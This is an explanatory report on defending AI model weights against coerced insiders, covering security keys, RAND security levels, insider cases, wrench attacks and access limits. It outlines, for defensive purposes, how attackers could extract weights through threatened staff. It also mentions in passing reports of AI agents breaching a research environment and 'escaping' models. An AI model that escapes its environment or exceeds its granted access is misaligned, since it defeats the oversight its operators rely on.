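# Protecting AI model servers with hardware security keys, and the risk of coerced insiders

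## Model servers, credentials and what coercion changes

AI companies keep their most capable models on computers that only some of their staff can reach. A company can control access by requiring a hardware security key, a small physical device that holds a private key and signs login requests. Security keys protect against the common ways of stealing a login, such as guessed passwords and fake login pages. They do not help against a coerced insider, a person with legitimate access who misuses it because someone has threatened them or their family. Beyond login technology, defending against coerced insiders depends on how much any one person can reach, who must approve a sensitive action, and how a frightened employee can get help.

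### What the weights are and where copies sit

Model weights are the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Training adjusts them until the model performs well, and they are then stored as ordinary files. Anyone who copies those files can run the model.

The research organisation RAND explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a copy of a model's weights is so valuable because the weights hold the results of all the expensive computing power, data and improvements in method that went into the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), but RAND thought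 an attacker might work that out from the weights.

The loss goes beyond money. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a thief can remove the safety training the developer added before release, and that the developer no longer controls who uses the model or for what. No one can recall a leaked copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

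The large size of model weights helps the defender. RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models already took up terabytes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a company's research know-how, which is held in documents, chat messages and people's heads and can leak in conversation. An attacker who threatens a researcher may get an idea out of them over the phone. To get the weights, someone has to gain access to a machine and move a very large amount of data, and a defender can obstruct both steps.

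A model server is a computer that stores a model's weights or runs the model. A large developer has many of them. Training clusters, which are large groups of linked processors, save the weights at intervals so that a crash does not waste the whole run. Inference servers load a finished copy and use it to answer users' requests. Researchers keep copies to test and modify, and backup systems keep more. Some customers or partners run a model on their own premises, so another organisation also holds a copy.

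An attacker will look for the least secure copy of the weights, and RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" of sensitive data as a route of attack. Thiergart observed in May 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to pull them back into data centres. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on basic security practices, which draws on what the leading AI developers do, recommends encrypting weights in databases, file systems and backups. Research copies can also be the most dangerous to lose, because a thief may not have to remove any safety training. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that staff who evaluate models often work with "helpful-only" versions that lack the public version's guardrails.

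### One engineer's path to a model server

Suppose an engineer has to find out why an inference server is returning garbled text. This requires privileged access, meaning permission to read or copy weights or to change the systems that protect them. Companies arrange this access differently, but a well-defended route to it looks roughly like this.

She opens her laptop and requests a connection. The server keeps no passwords of its own, so it redirects her to the company's identity provider, the central service that manages staff accounts and confirms identities to every other system. The identity provider first checks whether the company manages this laptop, whether its disk is encrypted, and whether it has the latest security updates. An attacker could get in through an infected machine even when the login is correct, or through a request trusted only because it comes from inside the office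 network. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises companies never to treat network location as sufficient protection and to check both the person and the device.

Next she plugs in her security key, types its PIN and touches it. The key signs a fresh challenge with a private key that never leaves the device, and the identity provider verifies the signature. This step is authentication. The standard definition comes from NIST, the US standards institute, whose *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set the rules for logging in to government systems. NIST defines authentication as the process by which someone proves "possession and control" of the authenticators tied to an account, in this case the security key.

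After the engineer proves her identity, a separate authorization system decides what she may do by looking up her permissions for this server and this task. Under least privilege, each person or program gets only the access needed for its task, and only for as long as needed. The engineer might get two-hour permission to read error messages and restart the service, but no permission to copy the weight files.

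If the request passes, she receives a session token, a temporary credential that her laptop sends with each later command so that she doesn't have to touch the security key every time. Until the token expires, systems treat anyone who presents it as her. Each system on the route logs the account, device, server, command and time. An audit is a review of these logs, by hand or with software, to establish who did what.

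### Four kinds of insider

An insider is anyone with legitimate access, including the engineer, contractors and the technician who replaces failed disks in the data centre. Insiders cause harm for very different reasons, and a control that stops one may have no effect on another.

A careless insider knows the rules and ignores them, or makes a mistake. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives examples such as letting a stranger follow you through a secure door and losing a storage device. RAND attributes much of insider risk to people who mean no harm.

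A deceived insider does what an attacker wants without realising it. The deception can go much further than a fake email. RAND notes that a spy can hide who they are, for example by posing as a start-up that pays people to try a new product, or by inventing a cause that suits the employee's politics. AI has made impersonation easier. In its revised 2026 guidance, CISA warned of AI-generated phishing messages and deepfakes aimed at employees, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

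A willing insider acts knowingly and by choice, for money, ideology or revenge. Most recent public cases at AI companies involve willing insiders. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee charged with stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Neither case, as reported, involved the theft of weights. OpenAI told reporters that it keeps its weights out of the main shared code repository.

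A coerced insider also knows what they are doing, but acts because of a threat. RAND's examples range from a petty criminal who finds out where an employee lives to a state that jails or kidnaps the employee's relatives. Attackers can also create the threat by tricking an employee into one small breach, such as copying a harmless-looking file. They then reveal how serious the breach was and threaten to expose it unless the employee continues. An employee who was deceived at first can therefore be acting under coercion within a week.

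Coerced insiders fit badly into the official categories. CISA divides insider threats into unintentional ones, caused by negligence or accident, and intentional ones, which it defines by personal benefit or grievance. Security Today's account of the 2026 revision describes much the same division into malicious, negligent and unintentional conduct. An engineer who copies weights because a stranger is holding her son is neither negligent nor aggrieved, and she gains nothing. An insider-threat team that follows these definitions will watch for resentment, debts and sudden wealth, but a coerced engineer may show none of these.

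The table below compares common controls across the four kinds of insider. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. Multi-party authorization means the system requires more than one person to approve a sensitive action. The last column is based on how each control operates and on cases from banking and the nuclear industry, not on trials at AI companies.

| Control | Careless | Deceived | Willing | Coerced |
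|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Prevents many mistakes | Helps people spot false requests | Little effect | Useful if it teaches people how to get help |
| Login with a security key | Makes a leaked password much less useful | Stops fake login pages, but not a trick that gets the person to act | No effect | No effect on a login the person makes |
| Background and loyalty checks | Little effect | Little effect | Catch some people | Little effect |
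| Threat of dismissal or prosecution | Encourages care | Little effect, since the person sees no wrongdoing | Deters some people | Weak when the attacker's threat is worse |
| Least privilege and egress limits | Reduce the loss | Reduce the loss | Reduce the loss | Reduce the loss |
| Multi-party authorization | A colleague may catch the error | A colleague may see through the trick | Requires an accomplice or a dupe | Attacker must also win over, fool or threaten a colleague |
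| Logging and monitoring | Finds mistakes | May expose odd activity | Deters and detects | May detect, but deters little |
| Duress signal (a covert alarm) | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Brings help, if the person dares to use it |

Controls that depend on a person's state of mind are not equally effective across the columns. *Malicious Insider Threats*, a research summary, similarly distinguishes between people who mean no harm, saying that better training and procedures can prevent honest mistakes, while negligence should be addressed by getting workers more engaged in their jobs. Limits on what an account can do apply whatever the person's motive. The Frontier Model Forum recommends least privilege and approval by several administrators against both negligent and malicious insiders, and neither control requires the defender to know which kind of insider is using the account.

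Companies rely heavily on punishment to deter insiders, but it works less well against coercion than against bribery. An employee who considers a bribe weighs the money against the chance of getting caught and the penalty, so the company can make the bribe less attractive by raising either. A coerced employee may be weighing the same penalty against harm to a child or a parent, and few people would put their career, or even their liberty, first. A harsher penalty might also backfire by giving the employee another reason to hide the coercion. Punishment can still deter employees who face milder threats, since someone threatened with an embarrassing disclosure may well decide that prison would be worse.

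Loyalty screening has the same problem. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a study of security failures written for nuclear operators, Bunn and Sagan (2014) argue that coercion can turn completely trustworthy employees into threats, and that no background check can stop people from acting to protect their families. Their main example is the 2004 Northern Bank robbery in Northern Ireland. The vault opened only if two managers worked together. The robbers took two managers' families hostage, forced the managers to help, and stole £26 million. Bunn and Sagan also cite a 1980 RAND study of major crimes, which concluded that such tactics often succeed. Failed attempts are less likely to become famous, so these cases show that the method can work but are weak evidence of how often it does.

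After the robbery, prosecutors charged one of the two managers with taking part willingly and called the kidnapping of his family a sham. He denied it, and the court acquitted him. If investigators with years to work on a case can struggle to tell a willing insider from a coerced one, a security team watching a live session has little chance. A defence that depends on making this distinction first will probably come too late.

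### A taken credential and a forced login

A coerced insider passes a login check because the check verifies who is logging in, not whether that person is acting freely. An engineer under threat uses her own laptop and security key and enters the right PIN. She has the correct permissions, and everything the log records about her is accurate.

In NIST's standards, "authentication intent" means confirming that a person intends to log in. A system does this by requiring an action, such as touching the security key. This helps prevent malicious software from logging in without the user's knowledge, but it doesn't show that the user is acting freely, because a person under coercion can also touch the key deliberately.

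An attacker who coerces an engineer can make her hand over her security key and PIN and then log in without her, or make her log in herself and carry out instructions.

A defender tries to make a stolen credential useless to anyone but its owner. The device check will reject the attacker's own laptop, and a security key that needs a fingerprint is harder to use without its owner. Once the owner can report the theft, the company can cancel the key.

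*Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* describes a secret that its owner cannot give away. Users spent 30 to 45 minutes on a computer game, pressing keys to catch falling circles, while a hidden sequence of 30 keystrokes kept repeating. They learned the sequence without being able to recite it. In a test straight afterwards, they caught 79.2% of the circles in the trained sequence and 70.6% in unfamiliar ones, and this gap served as proof of identity. The method was not ready for daily use, since the difference was statistically clear for only 25 of 35 people. More fundamentally, the design assumes that an attacker may coerce the user beforehand but must then take the login test alone. It offers no protection if the attacker forces the user to take the test.

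*Chill-Pass* (Wolotsky, Husain and Choe, 2016) addresses that forced login, which it describes as more realistic and much harder to prevent. The system identified people by their heart rate and brain waves while they listened to music that gave them chills. The stress of coercion was supposed to change these signals enough to block the login. The system recognised its users with over 90% accuracy, but the preliminary experiment had only five subjects, all students. The claim that matters most here, that coercion would disrupt the signals, was an expectation based on earlier research on stress. Stress is also a poor indicator of coercion, because an engineer called out at night to repair a failing server may be just as stressed, and the company urgently needs to let her in.

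A forced login can look like a normal one. The attacker can hold an engineer's relative hostage in another city while she logs in at her usual desk. No stolen device turns up in the wrong place, and the company has no lost key to cancel. The defender has two options. One is to give her a safe way to raise the alarm, such as the second, covert login secret that *Ask for Alice* (2023) describes as a practical answer to coercion. The other is to design the systems beyond the login so that one person's access, whether used freely or under coercion, is not enough to steal the weights.

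## Assessing the threat of coercion and choosing a level of protection

A company defending against coercion has to decide which attackers to plan for, because stopping a local criminal costs far less than stopping an intelligence agency. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is a detailed starting point that later work has built on. It sorts attackers into five categories and estimates how well each could carry out 38 methods of attack, including extortion.

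### How likely extortion is to work

RAND's operational capacity (OC) categories, OC1 to OC5, describe the resources behind a single operation. An intelligence agency could run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another that matters more to it.

| Category | Resources for one operation | Typical attacker | Extortion score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | 1 | Up to 20% |
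| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone | 1 | Up to 20% |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources | Crime syndicate, industrial spies, disgruntled employee | 4 | 60–80% |
| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Intelligence agency on a standard operation | 4 | 60–80% |
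| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 5 | Over 80% |

The chance of success applies to one operation against an average technology company with only basic security. An operation succeeds if the extortion brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. A score of 4 therefore means that a gang has a 60–80% chance of getting closer to the weights, not of stealing them. The chance should be lower against a company with strong internal controls.

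The scores also don't measure how often people will try. If five amateurs each made an independent attempt with a 20% chance of success, the top of the lowest band, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

The low scores for OC1 and OC2 seem inconsistent with RAND's remark that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten them. This may be partly because the scores also reflect whether an attacker would go ahead, given the cost and risk. Making a threat is easy, but the attacker must also pick an employee with useful access, know what to demand and keep up the pressure until the data has been stolen. An amateur with $1,000 and a few days will rarely manage all of that.

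Each of these numbers is a rough centre of expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 experts, only two of them specialists in insider threats, and most commented on fewer than half of the methods. They broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but differed widely on human-intelligence attacks, which work through people and include bribery and extortion. Across all methods, they agreed less about the most capable attackers than about weaker ones. A defender can reasonably conclude that extortion by a competent group would probably work against a poorly prepared company, but can't conclude much from the difference between a 4 and a 5.

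The scores are more useful for comparing methods. For OC3 attackers, RAND scores extortion and bribery at 4 and breaking into tamper-resistant hardware at 1. On those estimates, a criminal group would find it much easier to threaten the owner of a security key than to extract the private key from the device. Social engineering (tricking people) scores 5, so most attackers would probably try deception before threats. Security keys block some of that deception, so a company that deploys them well may push determined attackers towards threats and bribes, although RAND did not study this effect.

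Extortion can begin without a threat. RAND describes attackers who look for employees with access and some vulnerability, often through a professional contact such as a business proposal or a meeting at a conference. The attacker might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a small leak would slow it down, or hire a local criminal to offer an employee $1,000 for a minor favour. Either way, the attacker can later threaten to expose what the employee did.

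Attackers who hide who they work for protect themselves, since an employee who reports the approach can't say who was behind it. Harsher methods, such as arresting or kidnapping relatives, are more difficult and riskier for the attacker. Coercion that starts with one favour and gradually demands more is easier for a defender to interrupt, because the employee can report the first favour before the demands grow. Few will do so if they expect the company to fire them for it.

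### What the public cases prove

There is no publicly documented case of anyone threatening an AI company's employee to obtain model weights. The known cases and accusations involve insiders who, as far as anyone has shown, acted by choice.

The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Trial evidence showed that Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips, networking and software of Google's AI data centres. They would help someone build such a centre, but they did not include a model's weights. While at Google, Ding was also secretly involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded.

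In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He is appealing, as MLex noted in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

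The case shows that a login check does little against someone with legitimate access. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026) notes that Ding used routine credentials and approved tools, and that such activity can go on for months without setting off traditional alarms. Identification cards have a similar weakness, since anyone can carry one and its use doesn't confirm that its owner is present. Prosecutors alleged that an intern used Ding's card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

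Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, of hiding a recording device behind a television in a conference room that executives used. The FBI arrested him on October 9, 2026, and the case has not yet gone to trial. The single charge, using a device to intercept conversations, carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI initiative (Metz and Mekelburg, *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*). They suggested that he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, but the complaint did not allege spying (AFP, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*).

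Alfozan's lawyer at the time, William Pernik, said the allegations "appear wholly out of character for him". Pernik stressed that prosecutors had charged Alfozan under a recording law and had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent, according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'* (2026). A later defence motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for either theory. Prosecutors replied that the defence had wrongly presumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. In November the judge released him on a $1 million bond, with a trial expected in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

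OpenAI said it had no indication of improper access to weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. The published accounts from both sides do not mention anyone threatening Alfozan. If the prosecutors are right, the case shows that an insider can get a microphone into a sensitive room. That would matter for coercion too because, as RAND notes, attackers can use eavesdropping to gather material for extortion.

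Other recent cases add little about coercion. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes three engineers accused of conspiring to take trade secrets from Google and other companies and of moving confidential data to places including Iran. The department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes a man accused of travelling from Texas to San Francisco in April 2026 to kill the chief executive of a major AI company, and of throwing a Molotov cocktail at a residence. The alleged attack suggests that violent strangers can find senior AI staff at home, but its aim was allegedly to kill, not to gain access.

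AI companies already expect spies to approach their staff. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint described OpenAI training sessions that warn of bribes, eavesdropping in cafés and agents who offer sex or romance. In one scenario, a spy who brings a child to a playground befriends an employee there. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told the newspaper that attackers may also look for personal secrets to use as blackmail, an informed opinion for which he did not cite a case.

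The lack of a public case should reassure a defender only a little. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A coerced employee has strong reasons to keep quiet, and so does a company that has lost valuable data. Still, this secrecy isn't evidence that coercion is happening, and nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can credibly estimate how often it does.

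### Evidence from outside AI companies

There are no documented cases of coercion in AI, so a defender has to learn from other fields. States sometimes pressure people through their relatives. RAND cites an accusation that Russia tried to force Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. Like AI staff, the officers had legitimate access to secrets that a foreign state wanted. But Russia and Ukraine have been in conflict since 2014, and a government might hesitate to make the same threat over a company's files.

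RAND also cites reports that China intimidates and coerces exiles and others around the world on an unparalleled scale. These campaigns show that moving abroad does not put someone out of a government's reach. They are weaker evidence that a government could force someone to steal, because governments mostly use this pressure to silence critics or bring people home. A critic can comply by staying quiet, but an engineer would have to carry out a difficult technical task inside a monitored company, perhaps over several weeks, with each day giving her employer another chance to notice.

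Many AI staff could be exposed to this kind of pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, according to the Wall Street Journal report. Some of these employees will have parents or siblings whom a foreign government can arrest. Having such relatives makes them possible victims of coercion but is not evidence of disloyalty. A company that treats them as suspects will make them less willing to report a threat. Staff without relatives abroad can face coercion too, since a criminal gang can threaten a child at a local school.

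Robberies of cryptocurrency holders resemble the coercion of insiders who hold security keys. Many holders keep the private key that controls their money on a small device called a hardware wallet. An attacker who can't extract the key can force the owner to approve a transfer. These crimes are called wrench attacks, after a web comic in which hitting someone with a $5 wrench is an easier way to get a password than breaking the encryption.

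Ordekian, Atondo-Siu, Hutchings and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive academic study, *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (2024), using interviews with victims and experts, news articles and online forums. The attackers ranged from organised gangs to friends and relatives, and their methods ranged from blackmail to murder. Some victims had advanced security knowledge. Victims often did not report the crime because they feared being targeted again. The security company CertiK counted 72 verified attacks worldwide in 2025, 75% more than in 2024. The true number is probably higher because of under-reporting, although some of the rise may come from closer attention by the press and police.

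The kidnapping of David Balland, a co-founder of the French hardware wallet maker Ledger, shows how coercion can get around good hardware. In January 2025 kidnappers took him and his partner from their home in central France, cut off one of his fingers and demanded a cryptocurrency ransom from another Ledger co-founder. They never had to defeat a Ledger device. Police freed Balland the next day and found his partner soon afterwards. Attackers could use the same method at an AI company, holding one employee to put pressure on a colleague.

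Wrench attacks are good evidence that criminals will use violence when a device protects something valuable and its owner can unlock it. They are much weaker evidence of how often AI staff will face violence. A cryptocurrency thief can get the money within minutes from one victim acting alone, and can spend it without finding a buyer. Someone stealing model weights has to move terabytes out of a company's systems and then sell or use the model, and the company can require other people to approve the transfer. These differences should discourage ordinary criminals more than states, which may want the model for themselves and can wait. The theft of a model is also harder to reverse, because copies can't be frozen the way investigators traced and froze most of the ransom paid in the Balland case.

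### Choosing a security level

RAND's five security levels correspond to its five categories of attacker. A system at SL3, for example, should be able to stop most OC3 operations. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table gives examples of measures relevant to insiders.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, basic security training |
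| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Login with hardware security keys, logging of sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Multi-party authorization, restricted software for using the weights, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | Limits enforced by hardware, a more advanced insider-threat programme |
| SL5 | Leading states' top-priority operations | Supervised access for everyone, isolated networks, personal protection for key staff |

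RAND includes hardware security keys in SL2. That level is not meant to handle insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A company can therefore require a security key for every sensitive login, meet the whole SL2 benchmark and still have no planned defence against a coerced engineer. SL3 is the first level meant to handle insiders.

This is because RAND generally placed each defence at the lowest level where the matching attackers scored above 1 for that attack. The score for extortion rises from 1 to 4 at OC3, so defences against it should start at SL3, but personal protection for staff appears only at SL5. At SL3 the defence relies mainly on limiting what a frightened employee can do, for example by reducing how many people can reach the weights and requiring several people to approve an action. A confidential way to report threats is cheap,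 unlike bodyguards, so a company has little reason to wait for SL5 before offering one.

SL3 may still be too low if a state is coercing the insider. RAND's typical OC3 insider has valuable access but few resources. An intelligence agency that threatens an engineer can combine her access with its own experts, money and patience. RAND's categories are cumulative, so an OC4 attacker has everything an OC3 attacker has, including the possible use of an insider. Only SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop an insider backed by those resources. A company worried mainly about criminal gangs can aim for SL3, while one whose model a foreign state would want needs to plan for at least SL4.

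A company can't determine from the levels alone which attackers it ought to resist. In its 2026 follow-up on research know-how, which uses the same attacker categories, RAND calls its framework descriptive. The framework sets out what security an organisation would need if it wanted to protect something from a given attacker. The company, or a government, still has to decide how bad a theft would be.

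RAND advises organisations to get one level working well before investing in the next, unless they need several levels within a few years and some measures would take too long if started later. It also warns that extra spending on defence against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in defence against another. For example, a company with excellent software security but no defence against extortion can still be attacked through its staff.

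### What laws, standards and company policies require

Current rules mention insiders but say little about coercion. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its chapter on safety and security, which covers the most capable models, each company is asked to state which attackers its security should withstand, and the list must include insiders. Its measures include background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights and training in how to recognise and report insider threats. The training is more relevant to coercion than the background checks, provided it covers what staff should do when someone threatens them.

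California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law does not set a security level or require a particular control, so a company could comply with a weak plan if it described the plan honestly and followed it.

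NIST is drafting guidance for AI data centres, SP 800-239. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, says that NIST lists insider threats among the dangers and recommends human involvement in critical operations, such as putting a model into use. The draft leaves personnel to a related initiative, so it covers the systems a coerced insider would misuse but not the support the insider would need. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, but Wiley Rein expects it to influence government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

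An auditor's certificate may be weak evidence of whether one engineer could take a model's weights. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models and found that none of the standards was designed for that purpose. One weakness it found is that they do not sufficiently cover access to the systems that hold checkpoints, the copies of a model that a company saves during training.

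AI companies' policies have set lower targets than the threat of coercion calls for. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* described these targets as they stood in 2025. Google DeepMind planned SL2, which does not cover insiders, for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI's framework made no concrete security commitments for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 covered insiders in general but excluded employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. It also excluded states that specifically targeted the company, including by compromising an insider. Someone judging a company's defences should check whether its current policy still contains exclusions like these, because they can mean that the policy does not cover a coerced engineer at all.

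The most demanding proposal comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology that brings together about 50 people from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and the national security field. It aims to let US AI companies reach SL5 in the coming years and activate it within three to six months of deciding to, according to its publication *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force has a working group on personnel security.

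The task force's draft standard, dated May 2026, focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings, buying specialised hardware and developing an organisation's skills. A company that wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029 would have to start now, because it could not add these measures quickly in an emergency. According to the draft, some of its requirements depart sharply from current practice, and a few may need government help. No law requires companies to follow the draft.

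### Whether SL4 and SL5 are worth their cost

RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain and argued over the details of SL3. They disagreed about the basic idea of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If either group is right, much of the money spent on SL4 and SL5 would be wasted. The most controversial measures were those most likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

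RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and Nevo, who led that work, estimated that full-scale SL5 data centres would need tens of billions of dollars. Stricter access rules would also slow staff down, which might cause a company to fall behind its competitors. A theft also does less damage if other companies will soon release equally capable models, which weakens the case for spending so much on any one model.

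Nevo replies that companies will spend too little on security if left to themselves. They bear only part of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model, and competition puts any company that invests heavily in security by itself at a disadvantage. He therefore wants the US government to pay for research and small pilot facilities first, then build full-scale centres with industry. He argues that this need not slow AI progress, because developing the tools early would keep SL5 available without forcing anyone to use it immediately.

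The argument for preparing for SL5 is stronger than the argument for applying it everywhere now. Research and planning cost much less than building full-scale centres, and a company that has done neither cannot catch up in the few months after its model becomes a target. But a design protects nothing until it is used, and a state could steal today's model before the new centre opens.

A company can address coercion without first settling the dispute about SL5. Multi-party authorization and tighter access belong to SL3, and reporting channels for threatened staff need no new data centre. SL4 moves critical limits from software into hardware, which helps if a state coerces an administrator. An attacker can often force an administrator to change a software setting from her desk, but needs more than her login if the change requires physically altering equipment in a guarded building.

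## Limiting who can reach the weights and how much they can take

A coerced employee can give an attacker only what she can reach, so a company can limit the damage by reducing access before anyone makes a threat. It first lists every copy of the weights and every route to them, and deletes the copies nobody needs. It then replaces standing permissions with ones that expire, and access to the weight files with narrow interfaces that let staff use a model without reading its weights. An egress limit, which restricts outbound data, slows any theft that gets past these measures.

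### Finding every copy and every route

The list has to cover every model server and backup, including those at other organisations' sites. It also has to include compressed and modified versions of the weights, because those are worth stealing too.

A researcher can make the list of stored copies out of date in minutes by copying a model to another server. At SL2, RAND expects a company either to block unapproved copies or to search its network for them regularly. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, and each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes one way to enforce this, using technical controls that stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. Without such a block, an attacker could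 force an engineer to move the weights to a poorly guarded server and steal them from there.

Routes to the weights are harder to list than copies of them, because people can often get to the weights without permission to read them. For example, an engineer who can edit the program that guards the weights can change what it allows. RAND therefore counts work on that code, and on any settings that affect security, as sensitive, just like opening the weights. The table lists some routes that a company can easily overlook.

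| Who has the route | What they could do under threat | How to narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators of staff accounts | Grant access to themselves or to an account the attacker controls | Require another person's approval for any grant that reaches weights |
| Engineers who deploy code to model servers | Install a program that reads the weights | Require review of changes, and keep the number of deployers small |
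| Cloud provider's staff | Use their control of the underlying machines | Use dedicated machines and encryption the provider cannot undo |
| Data-centre technicians | Carry out a disk, which a network limit would not stop | Encrypt disks, and escort anyone who handles them |
| Backup operators | Restore an old copy somewhere less secure | Delete unneeded backups, and guard the rest like the live copy |
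| Contractors and suppliers | Use a credential that the company has forgotten | Give every credential an owner and an end date |

A company can overlook a contractor's route to its models for weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that programs use to call a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights. The contractors could use the models but not copy them, and a company has to record those two kinds of access separately.

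Software can do some of the searching for routes to the weights. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI uses AI models to search its systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections. This suits a large company, where no one person knows every route. The resulting list of routes would be very useful to an attacker, so the company should guard it about as carefully as the weights.

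A company that rents servers has less control over who can touch them. At SL3, RAND allows no third-party service to access the weights and says the machines that store them should not be shared with other organisations. Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections to models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Its May 2025 report on ASL-3 says partners that host its models must have equivalent controls, including approval for access, audit logs and protection against insiders. An attacker can still threaten a partner's technician, and the AI company may never hear of it. Confidential computing addresses this problem more directly by keeping the weights encrypted while a machine is using them.

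### Break-glass access

Break-glass access lets engineers bypass normal approval in an emergency, and the company logs and reviews its use. A company needs it because the approval system can fail during an outage, when engineers have to act quickly. An attacker who controls an engineer would want to use this route and could easily invent an emergency to justify it.

The company can make emergency access much less dangerous by separating the power to restore a service from the power to read weights. An engineer can restart a server, undo a faulty update or send traffic to another site without opening a weight file. An emergency account should have only those powers, and the egress limit should stay in force while someone is using the account. The security team should get an alert as soon as anyone opens it, because the weights could be gone before anyone reviews the log the next day.

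Bypasses of security controls build up. When Anthropic reported on its new controls in May 2025, it said it was still working to resolve and reduce "exceptions and bypasses". At SL5, RAND would put security well ahead of keeping the service running, for example by forbidding staff to connect an outside device to an isolated network even to fix a critical fault. A company with millions of customers will find that hard to accept, but few companies would need to go that far if their emergency accounts couldn't read the weights.

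### Permissions that expire

A standing permission lasts until someone remembers to remove it. An engineer who needed the weights for a project in March may still be able to read them in December, when the project is over and someone threatens her. RAND's SL3 benchmark rules out persistent access for anyone, so people have to renew their permissions periodically.

In October 2024, Anthropic announced a plan to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights and instead grant temporary access with the smallest possible set of permissions. By May 2025, according to Anthropic's ASL-3 report, an employee who needed the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expired automatically. Programs need the same restrictions, because anyone who can edit a nightly job with standing access to the weights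 can use that job to reach them.

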